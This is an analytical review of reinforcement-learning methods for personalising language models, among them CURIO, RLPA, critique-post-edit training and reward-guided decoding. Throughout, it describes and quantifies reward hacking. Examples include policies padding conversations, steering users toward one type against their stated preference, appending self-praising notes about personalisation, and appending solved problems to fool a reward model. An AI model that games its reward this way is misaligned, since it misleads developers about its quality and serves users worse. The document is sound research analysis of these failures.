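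In a second experiment, the policy acts as a health adviser that questions a simulated user over several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy. It receives the extrinsic reward only if the recommendation matches the strategy that the user's predefined profile calls for. Within the simulation, this final reward is exactly the true reward, whereas the teacher's final reward is another model's assessment of the lesson.

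### Rewards for being right and rewards for being sure

The bonuses differ in whether they depend on the user's actual type and in whether they reward the classifier's belief or only a change in it. Let $u^{*}$ be the user's true type, $N$ the number of types, and $b_{t+1}(u^{*})$ the probability that the classifier gives to the true type after the latest exchange. The accuracy reward is how far this probability exceeds a blind guess:

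$$r_{\text{acc}} = b_{t+1}(u^{*}) - \frac{1}{N}$$

The entropy reward needs no true type. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{u} b(u)\,\ln b(u)$$

The entropy $H(b_{t+1})$ equals $\ln N$ when the classifier assigns equal probability to all $N$ types and zero when it assigns all the probability to one. The entropy reward, $\ln N - H(b_{t+1})$, therefore increases with the classifier's confidence, regardless of which type it favours.

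The differential versions reward the change since the previous turn. Differential accuracy is $b_{t+1}(u^{*}) - b_t(u^{*})$, and differential log accuracy is the same difference taken between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Differential entropy is the drop in entropy, $H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})$. (These formulas leave out the discount factor.)

Suppose a student wants stories and the classifier starts at 50:50. The table shows the bonus if the next exchange moves the classifier to the right answer or to the wrong one.

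| Bonus | Probability of "stories" rises to 0.9 | Probability of "stories" falls to 0.1 | When the policy receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.40 | −0.40 | Every turn while the belief lasts |
| Differential accuracy | +0.40 | −0.40 | Once |
| Differential log accuracy | +0.59 | −1.61 | Once |
| Entropy | +0.37 | +0.37 | Every turn while the belief lasts |
| Differential entropy | +0.37 | +0.37 | Once |

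Both entropy rewards give the teacher the same amount whether the classifier ends up assigning 90% probability to the right style or to the wrong one.

### What the bonus achieved when the final reward was exact

The exercise task gives the most favourable evidence. Before reinforcement learning, the adviser chose the right strategy for 54% of users. Training on the final reward alone raised this to 68.5%, and the best CURIO bonus raised it to 87.5%. According to Wan and colleagues, the adviser trained without a bonus did worse because it had memorised links between strategies and superficial details of the training users, and these links failed with new users. The advisers trained with a bonus had instead learned to ask questions that distinguish types of user.

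The differential entropy reward did nearly as well on this task, at about 84%, even though it does not depend on the user's true type. The exact final reward probably helped, because an adviser that makes the classifier confident in the wrong type is likely to recommend the wrong strategy and lose that extrinsic reward. The result therefore supports rewarding confidence when training includes another check on the answer, which the teaching task lacked.

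### Two sets of win rates

In the teaching task, Google's Gemini model compared pairs of conversations, one from a teacher trained with a bonus and one from a baseline teacher trained on the final reward alone. Gemini judged which conversation better suited the student's true preference and, separately, which was better overall. A win rate of 50% means the bonus made no difference.

Two versions of the paper give different results for the same three rewards.

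| Reward | Personalisation: July 2025 revision | Personalisation: other version | Quality: July 2025 revision | Quality: other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.09% | 63% | 12.66% | 40.5% |
| Differential accuracy | 57.28% | 75.25% | 28.16% | 40.25% |
| Differential log accuracy | 75.95% | 74% | 54.43% | 57.5% |

All three rewards beat the baseline on personalisation in both versions, but only differential log accuracy did so without a loss of quality. The other two rewards ranked in a different order in each version, so the data do not show which of them personalises better. The accuracy reward scored 63% in one version and 92% in the other. This difference is much larger than chance would explain in a few hundred comparisons, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details of the training or the judging.

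The improvement in quality from differential log accuracy is also less certain than it appears. The July percentages all match whole numbers of wins out of 316, and those in the other version match whole numbers out of 400. If these were the numbers of comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for quality would be about 49% to 60% in the July revision, which includes 50%, and about 53% to 62% in the other version. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

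The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings describes the method as personalising conversations while maintaining their quality. The July figures support that claim for only one of Wan and colleagues' three rewards. The teacher trained on the accuracy reward won 291 of 316 comparisons on personalisation but lost 276 of 316 on quality. A developer who tracked only how well the lessons matched the student's style would have chosen this teacher, even though Gemini ranked its conversations lowest for quality.

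Gemini had access to the student's true preference, which makes it a better check than the classifier that supplied the bonus. But it is still a language model judging conversations with a simulated student, and nobody measured whether real students learned more.

### Why the accuracy reward prolonged conversations

Wan and colleagues found that accuracy rewards led to prolonged conversations. This is unsurprising, because the teacher can increase its total reward by talking for longer without learning anything more about the student. Suppose the teacher's first question raises the classifier's belief in the student's true type from 0.5 to 0.9, where it stays. The accuracy reward is then 0.4 on every turn, which adds up to 4 over 10 turns and 8 over 20. The differential accuracy reward is 0.4 on the first turn and zero afterwards, so the total is 0.4 in both conversations.

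The final score for the lesson may not be enough to prevent padding. If a concise 10-turn lesson scores 1 and a padded 20-turn lesson scores −1, the totals with the accuracy reward are 5 and 7, so the padded lesson has the higher total. More generally, padding increases the total whenever each extra turn lowers the final score by less than 0.4.

Longer conversations may also explain part of the contrast between the 92% and the 13%. A teacher who talks for twice as long has twice as many opportunities to mention stories to a student who likes them, and Gemini may have counted each mention as evidence of personalisation. The published win rates don't separate the effect of length from that of the teaching, as a comparison between conversations of equal length would.

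A developer could also fix the number of turns, or divide the total bonus by the number of turns. Dividing gives 0.4 for both conversations in the example, but it also gives the model a new incentive to finish early, before the student says anything that might lower the classifier's confidence.

### The shaping theorem and the last turn

The differential rewards are examples of potential-based shaping, the kind of bonus covered by the theorem that Wan and colleagues cite. The potential $\phi$ is the probability of the true type for differential accuracy, the logarithm of that probability for differential log accuracy, and the negative of the entropy for differential entropy. Adding up the bonuses shows why the theorem's guarantee can fail when a conversation ends.

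Over $T$ turns, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\phi(b_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\phi(b_t) = \gamma^{T}\phi(b_T)-\phi(b_0)$$

The terms for turns 1 to $T-1$ appear in both of the middle sums and cancel. Unless $\phi(b_T)$ is the same for every policy (for example, zero), the bonus amounts to an extra reward at the end for the state the policy leaves the classifier in.

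The differential accuracy reward can change which policy is best. Suppose $\gamma=1$, the starting belief is 0.5 and there are two hypothetical teachers. The first teaches a good lesson that scores 0.7 and leaves the classifier 60% sure of the student's true type. The second spends most of the lesson questioning the student, scores 0.5 and leaves the classifier 95% sure. Without the bonus, the first teacher does better, 0.7 to 0.5. With it, the first totals $0.7+0.1=0.8$ and the second totals $0.5+0.45=0.95$.

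If the developer sets the final potential to zero, the last bonus becomes $0-\phi(b_{T-1})$, a deduction that cancels whatever the teacher gained on earlier turns. Both teachers' bonuses then add up to −0.5, and the good lesson again scores higher, 0.2 to 0. The policy no longer receives a lasting reward for knowing the student. The bonus only gives some feedback earlier, so a useful early question gets credit at once instead of many turns later. This matches Wan and colleagues' hope that shaping only makes a good policy easier to learn.

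The damage an uncorrected final term can do depends on the potential. The differential accuracy potential lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus can shift the comparison between two policies by at most one point, which hardly matters if lesson scores typically differ by ten. The logarithmic potential has no lower limit. If the classifier ends up giving the true type a probability of 0.001, the teacher loses about 6.2 points relative to the starting belief, even if the lesson was excellent and the classifier was wrong.

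Even where the theorem applies, it preserves the best policy for the extrinsic reward, which may not be the best policy for the user. For example, when the reward model was not given the student's preference, the baseline teacher settled on a style that Wan and colleagues call "role-playing video". No simulated student had asked for this style, but the reward model scored it highly. A bonus that meets the theorem's conditions would not change the ranking of such lessons.

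### The teacher who insisted on hands-on lessons

Rewarding confidence led to a different failure. Teachers trained with entropy rewards did very well with students of one type and badly with students of the other. In one example, the teacher insisted on a hands-on approach even though the student had said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the policy trying to make the classifier assign the student to one particular type.

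In these experiments, the student's type stayed fixed and only the classifier's belief about it changed, unlike in simulations where a model changes what the user wants. The teacher could change that belief because the classifier reads the whole conversation, including the teacher's own words. In an ordinary set of lessons, hands-on activities appear mostly with students who like them, so a classifier may treat the activity itself as a sign of the student's type. But the teacher doesn't know the type, so its choice of activity contains no information about the student beyond what the student has already revealed. A correct application of Bayes' rule would update only on the student's replies.

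An example with invented numbers shows when steering the conversation can earn more reward than listening to the student. Suppose a student likes stories, and their opening remark makes that type four times as likely as the hands-on type. The classifier doubles the odds of the story type after each storytelling exchange, but multiplies the odds of the hands-on type by ten after each hands-on exchange. After three storytelling exchanges, the odds are $4\times2^{3}=32$ to 1 for the correct type, or 97% confidence. After three hands-on exchanges, they are $10^{3}$ to 4, or 250 to 1, for the wrong type, which is 99.6% confidence. Measured from the 50:50 start, the differential entropy bonus totals 0.56 for listening to the student and 0.67 for ignoring the remark. The differential accuracy reward would total +0.47 for listening and −0.50 for ignoring the remark.

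If the classifier recognised both styles equally well, the entropy reward would favour listening in this example, because the student's remark and the lesson would both indicate the same type. The policy would therefore need another reason to steer towards one type, such as the classifier recognising that type more easily. It might also do so because a single habit is easier to learn than two styles and a rule for choosing between them. The entropy reward does little to discourage such a habit as long as the classifier ends up confident.

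A developer could test the explanation by showing the classifier only the student's side of the conversation. If the teacher then stopped steering, the teacher's own words had been misleading the classifier. If the steering continued, the more likely cause would be that the simulated student went along with hands-on lessons and sounded like someone who enjoyed them.

Differential entropy also produced the steering, although it is a potential-based reward. One possible explanation is that the final term of the sum in the previous calculation was left in place, so the policy was still rewarded for ending the conversation with a confident classifier, whether or not the classifier was right. Another is that the reward model had no information about the student's preference, so giving everyone hands-on lessons may already have scored well enough. Training may also have stopped at a poor policy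 that the theorem does not rule out. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but they show that the potential-based form alone does not prevent steering.

An average over all students can hide the problem. If half the students want each style, and a teacher satisfies 95% of the hands-on group and 20% of the other group, it satisfies 57.5% overall. Separate results for each group are needed to show that the teacher has stopped adapting to the preferences of half its students.

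### Correct labels leave an incentive to exaggerate

Wan and colleagues recommend accuracy-based rewards because a policy cannot earn them by making the classifier confident of the wrong type. This removes the crudest form of steering, but a short calculation, which is not among their published findings, suggests that the plain and differential accuracy rewards still encourage a milder form.

Suppose the evidence in a conversation leaves a 70% chance that the student prefers stories, and the teacher can push the classifier's belief in stories to any value $q$ through its wording. The expected probability assigned to the true type is $0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$. An honest $q=0.7$ gives 0.58, while a false certainty of $q=1$ gives 0.70. The teacher therefore does best by making the classifier certain of the likelier type, even though that type is wrong 30% of the time. If most students in training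 prefer hands-on lessons and asking questions lowers the reward, the same incentive encourages the teacher to treat every student as a hands-on learner.

The log accuracy reward instead has an expected value of $0.7\ln q+0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at the honest belief, $q=0.7$. That belief gives −0.61, whereas a belief of 0.99 gives −1.39, because the penalty for being almost certain and wrong is so large. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. This may be why differential log accuracy was the only one of the three rewards not to reduce the quality of the conversations, although the experiments did not test this.

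The distinction also matters if some labels are wrong. With real people, a developer might have to rely on a questionnaire that records the wrong style for one user in five. If these errors are random, a belief $q$ in the true type has an expected accuracy of $0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q$. The incentive to identify the user is 40% weaker but still favours the true type. Under the log reward, the best belief in the true type becomes 80%, which matches the label's reliability. Systematic errors are more harmful. If the questionnaire tends to record "hands-on" for shy students who like stories, every accuracy-based reward encourages the teacher to make the classifier repeat the mistake.

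A developer with no labels can use only the entropy rewards, which produced the steering. This limits how directly the best CURIO results apply to a real service.

A correct label also does not ensure that the teacher uses what it has learned. The teacher could easily keep the classifier accurate by repeating "since you love stories" on every turn, much as models in experiments with profile-conditioned rewards have recited personal details.

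### Rewarding the profile and the response together

*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a related method, RLPA (reinforcement learning for personalised alignment), which adds a second reward for using what the model learns about the user. The policy talks to a simulated user and builds a profile of that user during the conversation. A profile reward compares the inferred profile with the user's true one, and a response reward scores how well the reply fits the inferred profile.

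The profile reward treats a profile as a set of slots, such as occupation or favourite sport, and computes an F1 score. This score combines precision, the share of the model's entries that are correct, with recall, the share of the true entries that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{correct entries}}{\text{entries in the inferred profile}+\text{entries in the true profile}}$$

If the true profile has ten entries and the model lists six, four of them correct, the F1 score is $8/16=0.5$. Wrong entries and omissions both lower the score. Like CURIO's accuracy reward, the score depends on the user's real attributes, so confidence alone doesn't increase the policy's reward. If the policy received the F1 score on every turn and could choose when to stop, it would again have an incentive to prolong conversations.

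The trained model reached an alignment score of 73.38 with both rewards, 66.19 with the response reward alone, and only 45.54 with the profile reward alone. A model can therefore become better at describing a user without answering that user much better, which is a serious limitation of rewarding identification alone. Adding the profile reward to the response reward raised the score by about 7 points, so knowing the user did help when the model was also rewarded for its responses.

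Zhao and colleagues report no collapse of the reward during training. This is more reassuring if the judge that measured alignment was independent of the judge that supplied the response reward. If the two share an underlying model or similar instructions, a reply that exploits the training judge would probably score well with the other too, and the alignment score would rise along with the reward. Researchers found CURIO's failures by examining student types separately and reading the conversations. An average alignment score could miss a similar failure in RLPA.

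The response reward also has a weakness in principle, though this is an inference from its design rather than an experimental finding. It scores a reply against a profile that the policy itself wrote, so the policy can raise the score by writing either a better reply or a profile that is easier to satisfy. For example, almost any competent reply fits the profile "likes clear, friendly answers", but a reply must be more specific to fit "is recovering from knee surgery and trains at home".

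The profile reward counteracts this, but how strongly depends on the weights. Suppose that a profile with one safe entry out of ten true ones has an F1 score of 0.18 and allows a response score of 0.95, while a more informative profile has an F1 score of 0.5 but allows a response score of only 0.7. With equal weights, the totals are 1.13 and 1.20, so the informative profile earns more reward. If the response reward counts double, the totals are 2.08 and 1.90, and the vague profile earns more. A developer could detect the problem by also scoring a sample of replies against the true profile. If the fit to the inferred profile kept improving while the fit to the true profile did not, the policy would be producing profiles that are easier to satisfy.

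### Log-probability rewards for user summaries

Nam and colleagues reward their summariser with the log probability of the user's actual choice. This resembles log accuracy, but it uses the choice instead of a true user type, so the reward can be computed for real people.

Unlike CURIO's two-type classifier, this reward can favour a summary that helps predict a choice but contains nothing specific to the user. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a probability of 60% without a summary. If the sentence "This user prefers accurate and complete answers" makes it score all responses more accurately, the probability might rise to 70%, and the reward would rise from −0.51 to −0.36. The same sentence would earn the same improvement for almost any user. The summariser would then have learned to write better instructions for the reward model rather than to personalise.

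Exchanging summaries between users would reveal whether a summary is generic. If a stranger's summary predicts a person's choices as well as the person's own summary does, their own has captured nothing individual. During training, a developer could reward the log probability of the user's choices given their own summary minus the log probability given a stranger's. In the example, the generic sentence would receive no reward, since both summaries would give 70%. A summary that raised the probability to 80% for its own user and left it at 60% for everyone else would receive $\ln(0.8/0.6)\approx0.29$. The developer would have to choose the strangers carefully, because a random stranger may have similar tastes, and an accurate summary would then receive too little reward.

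## Experiments that reward answers for fitting a user profile

A service that has a profile of its user can reward each answer for suiting that profile. The policy can then easily raise its score by mentioning the profile, whether or not the answer needs it. Researchers have observed this in training and have tried to prevent it with reward models that write a critique before giving a score.

### Answers that recite the profile

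Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, paired 20,000 questions with user profiles. Five language models answered each question, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5. Two answers became a training pair only if their ratings differed by more than two points. The main dataset had about 18,000 examples. The policies started as the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each policy first learned to imitate the better answers and was then trained with PPO.

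With a Bradley-Terry reward model, PPO trained the policy to end its answers with a short note saying that the answer took the user's traits into account. The note raised the reward considerably but barely improved the answer. The policy also added irrelevant personal details. In one example, a robotics manager wants a hotel restaurant with healthy light meals during an exhibition in Shanghai. The answer uses her name, mentions her Tesla and compares a Japanese restaurant to the precision of the servo motors she studies. It ends with a note that it fully considers her profession, diet and habits.

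Some users may enjoy an irrelevant detail, which at least resembles personalisation, but the closing note serves only to raise the answer's score. Both habits probably arose because the reward model had learned to reward references to the user's interests, as in the invented example of the electricity bill. A closing note fits several such references into one sentence. The large quality gaps in the training pairs may have made the problem worse, because a reward model could rank most pairs correctly without learning to distinguish relevant references from irrelevant ones.

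### Similar test accuracy, different policies

To compare policies, Zhu and colleagues took 300 questions from PersonaFeedback, a benchmark for personalised answers. GPT-4.1 judged whether each policy's answer was better than GPT-4o's. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so the team fitted the judge's choices with a formula that includes length:

$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right)$$

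Here $\theta$ is the difference in quality between the two models, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\varphi$ is the effect of length on the judge. Setting $\varphi$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the policy would win if the answers were equally long. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

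| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 51.78% | 51.65% | 995 |
| Generative | 59.50% | 58.86% | 409 |
| Generative, with edited answers added | 64.07% | 62.64% | 447 |

A generative reward model writes a critique of a response before scoring it. The policy trained with one won more often than the Bradley-Terry policy, with answers less than half as long. Controlling for length barely changed the Bradley-Terry policy's win rate, which suggests that its longer answers helped it little with GPT-4.1 as the judge. However, this adjustment corrects only for length. Zhu and colleagues report that superficial cues could mislead the judge as well as the reward model, so the 51.78% win rate may still be too high.

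The usual test of a reward model gave little indication of this difference. On PersonaFeedback's fixed pairs of answers, the 14-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model picked the better answer 78.7% of the time, and the generative model of the same size 80.6%. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 77.6% and 77.5%.

A fixed test can miss the problem because its answers come from models that never trained against this reward. Suppose one test pair in a hundred contains a closing note, and the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by only one percentage point. But if adding a note raises the score during PPO training, the policy can learn to add one to nearly every answer, and the same error then affects most of its output.

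Training still improved the policy despite reward hacking. In the main experiment, the smaller policy's win rate was 38.5% after imitation and 53.1% after PPO with the Bradley-Terry model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, reached 37.6%. PPO also beat imitation and DPO on two other benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from cues that influenced the judge, but the results suggest that the policy improved and exploited its reward at the same time.

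*Correlated Proxies* does not count a policy as reward hacking if it ends up better than the reference model. The harm from hacking is visible here only in the comparison with the generative reward. A developer who checked only that the new policy beat the old one would have found a large improvement and might have released a model that praises its own answers.

### The critique and its list of penalties

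To build the generative reward model, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, write critiques of the answers and score each one from −5 to 5 for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 22,000 of these examples. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores:

$$r = 0.35\,r_{\text{help}} + 0.40\,r_{\text{pers}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{nat}}$$

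Writing the critique before the score may help because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones. For example, a critique that describes a closing note as unnecessary makes a low score for naturalness more likely. A Bradley-Terry model has to score the answer without writing a critique first.

But the generative model's instructions also list penalties for the tricks that the Bradley-Terry policy had learned. A comment meant to boost the score loses 2 points for naturalness, which lowers the weighted reward by 0.5. An answer overloaded with irrelevant personal details loses 3 points for personalisation, which lowers it by 1.2. The recommended length is 300 to 400 tokens. For simple questions, every 100 tokens above that range lowers both helpfulness and naturalness by a point, so a 995-token answer would lose five points on each, or 3 points of reward after weighting.

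The policy's average of 409 tokens is close to the recommended range, which suggests that the length rule had a strong effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from writing critiques and how much from the penalties. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same penalised scores would help to separate the two, and would show whether developers could get most of the benefit from a reward model that needs less compute. A list of known tricks offers less protection against tricks that nobody has noticed yet.

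Experiments on reasoning problems show that a generative reward model can also fail badly. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies learned to append a different, already solved problem to their answers. The reward model then evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the actual task fell to nearly zero. A strict answer format that allowed nothing after the answer fixed this. In a variant that also rewarded the share of correct steps, policies split simple operations into many trivial steps. These tasks involved no user profile, but they show that a reward model's written evaluation can address the wrong part of a response.

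### Learning from edited answers

The second part of the method uses the critique as advice. The policy answers a question, the reward model criticises the answer, and the policy writes a revision from the question, answer and critique. The reward model scores both versions, and PPO trains the policy on a mixture of the two. If the policy seldom writes a good personalised answer unaided, ordinary sampling may never produce one to reinforce. The critique makes such an answer more likely, and training then raises its probability when no critique is present. To keep training stable, the team limited how much the difference between having and not having the critique could affect an update.

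In the restaurant example, the revision drops the name, the car and the closing note. It recommends two restaurants within a short walk of the exhibition and suggests a time to book. This looks more useful, but its value depends on whether the details are true. The reward model is instructed to penalise invented facts, but it receives only the question, profile and answer, so it can't look up a restaurant. A policy could learn that specific details score well even when they are made up.

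Edits helped only when the reward model was not used to select them. PPO without edits achieved a win rate of 59.5%. Training on a random selection of edits raised this to between 61.4% and 64.1%, depending on how many edits the team included. Keeping the highest-scoring edits for each question lowered it to between 54.7% and 59.4%, and keeping the edits that had improved the score most lowered it to between 53.7% and 55.1%.

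Zhu and colleagues suggest that the policy also needs to learn from poor answers, which selecting by score removes. Alternatively, the highest-scoring edits may often have been ones that the reward model overrated, as in the best-of-$n$ calculation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When the team selected the highest-scoring edits across a whole batch of questions, the win rate fell to 29%, but much of that decline might be because some questions then contributed all four of their edits and others none.

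The size of the gain from editing is uncertain. With 300 questions, a win rate near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and results also vary between training runs. The reported 64.07% is the highest of 13 combinations of selection rule and number of edits, so it is probably somewhat too high. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent in places. For PPO with the 14-billion-parameter policy, the results table gives an overall win rate of 61.6%, but the text gives 65.2%. The second figure matches the average of the table's six separate scores, so the full method, which scored 76.8%, probably beat PPO by 11.6 percentage points rather than 15.2.

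The labels, critiques and final judgements all came from OpenAI models, though GPT-4.1, the final judge, took no part in training. Three human experts also judged a sample from the benchmark. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 was about the same as their agreement with one another, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.71 and 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using GPT-4.1 to judge ordinary answers, but it may not extend to the less ordinary answers from a policy that has exploited a reward model. The experts were also not judging answers to their own questions.

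### Reward accuracy and the quality of new text

Other experiments have tested more widely whether an accurate personalised reward produces good answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared several published methods using reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. At each step, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the program chooses the token $v$ with the highest value of

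$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t}, z)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $z$ is the user profile, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the reward.

Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark from the abstracts and titles of researchers' own papers, so that they could measure quality without using a model as judge. A language model writes a title for each abstract, and is scored by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words its title shares with the real one. They also recorded how often each reward model scored the title it had guided above an unguided one. The table shows some results for a policy with 7 billion parameters. LoRE is a method similar to reward factorisation, and LoRE-Alt trains it in alternating steps.

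| Guidance | Reward accuracy on fixed pairs | Word overlap with the real title | Wins according to its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5 | – |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| The user's own past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

The shared reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRE, but the titles produced with each were equally close to the real ones. LoRE-Alt was as accurate as the shared model but produced worse titles on average, though its results varied widely between training runs. By its own scores, it improved the title in 96% of cases. Researchers who evaluate a guided policy with the reward model that guided it can therefore report a nearly perfect result when the text has not improved.

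Across model sizes, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and word overlap was between −0.11 and −0.15. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the negative values reflect reward hacking. But if each of the nine methods with both measurements counts once, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.27 in either direction. The data are therefore consistent with no relationship and do not show that more accurate rewards make titles worse.

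The benchmark is also an imperfect test of personal taste. The rejected titles came from other papers on similar topics, so a reward model may identify the right title from its subject matter without learning anything about the researcher's style. That may be why a shared reward model did so well. A researcher might also be just as happy with a title that shares few words with the published one.

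Reward-guided decoding provides only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. It applies the reward to unfinished text, but most reward models learn from complete answers, so a title might go wrong because the reward model can't score its first three words. PPO avoids this source of error because the reward model scores the finished answer. However, PPO also changes the policy's weights over many thousands of answers, so it can train the policy to add a closing note regularly even if the original model almost never wrote one. A reward that does little harm in decoding could therefore do more in training. Scoring partial text is also unlikely to explain every failure, because a reward model designed to score individual tokens gave its own titles higher scores in 99.8% of cases, while their overlap with the real titles fell slightly.

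*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how three benchmarks, including its own, rank reward models with how well those models perform in best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO. Its own ranking correlated at 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results. The other two benchmarks, built from existing conversation data, reached at most 0.09 and 0.14. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where 1 is perfect, its PPO score was 0.93, against 0.66 and 0.70 for the others.

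These correlations are all multiples of 1/35, as rank correlations across six reward models would be. If there were only six, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The new benchmark may be a better guide than the older ones, but a correlation of 0.37 is too weak and too uncertain for a developer to choose a reward model without a trial training run.

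### Profiles drawn from real conversations

In the experiments so far, the profiles came with the dataset or from a user's labelled choices. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, instead used a language model to summarise each user's past conversations in WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each request, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 64 candidate answers, and a reward model scored them with the profile as part of its input. The policy then trained with DPO on preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates for each request, generating new candidates as it improved.

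The team evaluated the policy on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether the policy's answer or ChatGPT's original one suited that user better. The table gives the policy's win rates for personalisation, with and without a profile in the prompt at test time. The last row shows a variant trained on rewrites, in which the model revises an answer after the user's follow-up message.

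| Training | No profile at test time | Profile at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Rewards without a profile | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Rewards with a profile | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 54.6% | 62.5% |

Rewards that used the profile increased the personalisation score by 8.3 points compared with rewards that did not. They also improved o3's rating for following instructions, from 43.3% to 46.8%, so the policy became more personalised without getting worse at following requests.

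However, nearly all of the gain remained when the policy had no profile at test time. The policy may have learned to infer preferences from the conversation, which would be valuable, or it may have learned a general style that o3 rates as more personal, whoever the user is. The policy trained on rewrites gained about 8 points when it received a profile, while the policy trained on profile-based rewards gained only 1.3. Such a small gain is what one would expect if the reward model's scores depended only weakly on the profile, as Zollo and colleagues found when they put different personas in a reward model's prompt.

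Length may be part of the general style. On AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark that involves no user history, the policies trained with and without profiles had almost the same length-controlled win rates, 77.9% and 77.0%, but their plain win rates were 83.4% and 73.3%. This pattern usually means that the policy trained with profiles wrote longer answers and that the judge favoured them for their length. The o3 comparisons had no length control, so longer answers could account for some of the 8.3 points. Longer answers suit some users, but a policy that writes them for everybody is not adapting to individual preferences, as about half of the WildChat users the team examined seemed to prefer expansive answers and 36% concise ones.

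Jin and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 50 answers each, and they preferred the policy trained on profile-based rewards to the untrained model 74% of the time. The whole improvement is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of o3's preferences. But the judges were evaluating other people's conversations, and the comparison with the untrained model does not isolate the effect of the profile. Judging the answers against a stranger's history would show how much of the improvement is general, as would exchanging summaries between users.

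### Losses in safety and reasoning

Personalising a reward model can also damage abilities unrelated to the user's tastes. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reward model already trained to recognise safe answers and sound reasoning, and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its accuracy on those preferences rose, but its accuracy on safety and reasoning in RewardBench, a benchmark of general reward-model quality, fell by up to 20%.

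The loss was substantial on two synthetic datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM. The simulated users in P-SOUPS hold opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style, and disagree on every comparison. On Reddit summaries with real annotators, who disagreed on about half of the comparisons, safety and reasoning hardly changed, but personalisation also brought little benefit. Real users of a general chat service might fall somewhere between these cases.

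Dong and colleagues measured reward models and did not train policies on them, so the 20% does not measure an increase in unsafe answers. The result still matters for reinforcement learning, because a reward model that no longer scores dangerous answers lower than safe ones can't train a policy to avoid them. The cause may be simple forgetting. If a user's comparisons are all about tone and length, training on them does nothing to preserve what the reward model had learned about safety.

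One response is to keep the general reward separate from the personal one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, do this for agents, which are language models that plan and use tools. They compare each attempt's task-quality reward with those of other attempts at the same task. They adjust the preference reward using the running average and spread of each user's past rewards, which stops users with larger reward scales from dominating training. They then train the agent on a weighted sum of the two results.

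Separating the rewards prevents the personal data from overwriting the general reward model, but in a weighted sum, a high score on one reward can still make up for a low score on the other. With equal weights, an answer that is one standard deviation worse than average on the task and 1.5 standard deviations better on preference has a positive total, so training makes it more likely. That might be acceptable for a restaurant recommendation, but for a question about drug doses, a developer would need a minimum standard for task quality that no preference score could offset.

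### Accurate rewards that training failed to raise

A user can also be poorly served when the reward model is accurate and the policy has not exploited it. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied simulated robots and simulated users, each of whom wanted the robot to move in a particular way, such as at a certain speed. Each user had a separate reward model that was at least 90% accurate on comparisons outside its training data. Satisfaction ranged from 0 to 1 and fell as the robot's movement departed from the user's preference.

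With 12 users who differed only in preferred speed, ordinary PPO reached an average satisfaction of 0.34 for one type of robot. Users who wanted slow movement were fairly well satisfied, but others got almost no satisfaction. For a user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even when training increased from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps.

Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, trains the robot for easier users first, then starts from the resulting policies when training for harder ones. A robot that already runs at moderate speed can more easily discover that running faster raises the reward. At each stage, the program measures how well the saved policies suit every user, then selects the worst-served user for whom at least one policy works tolerably well. Average satisfaction rose to 0.51. Both methods used the same reward models, so the difference came from the training procedure.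 When the team randomised the order of users for the hardest targets, satisfaction fell sharply.

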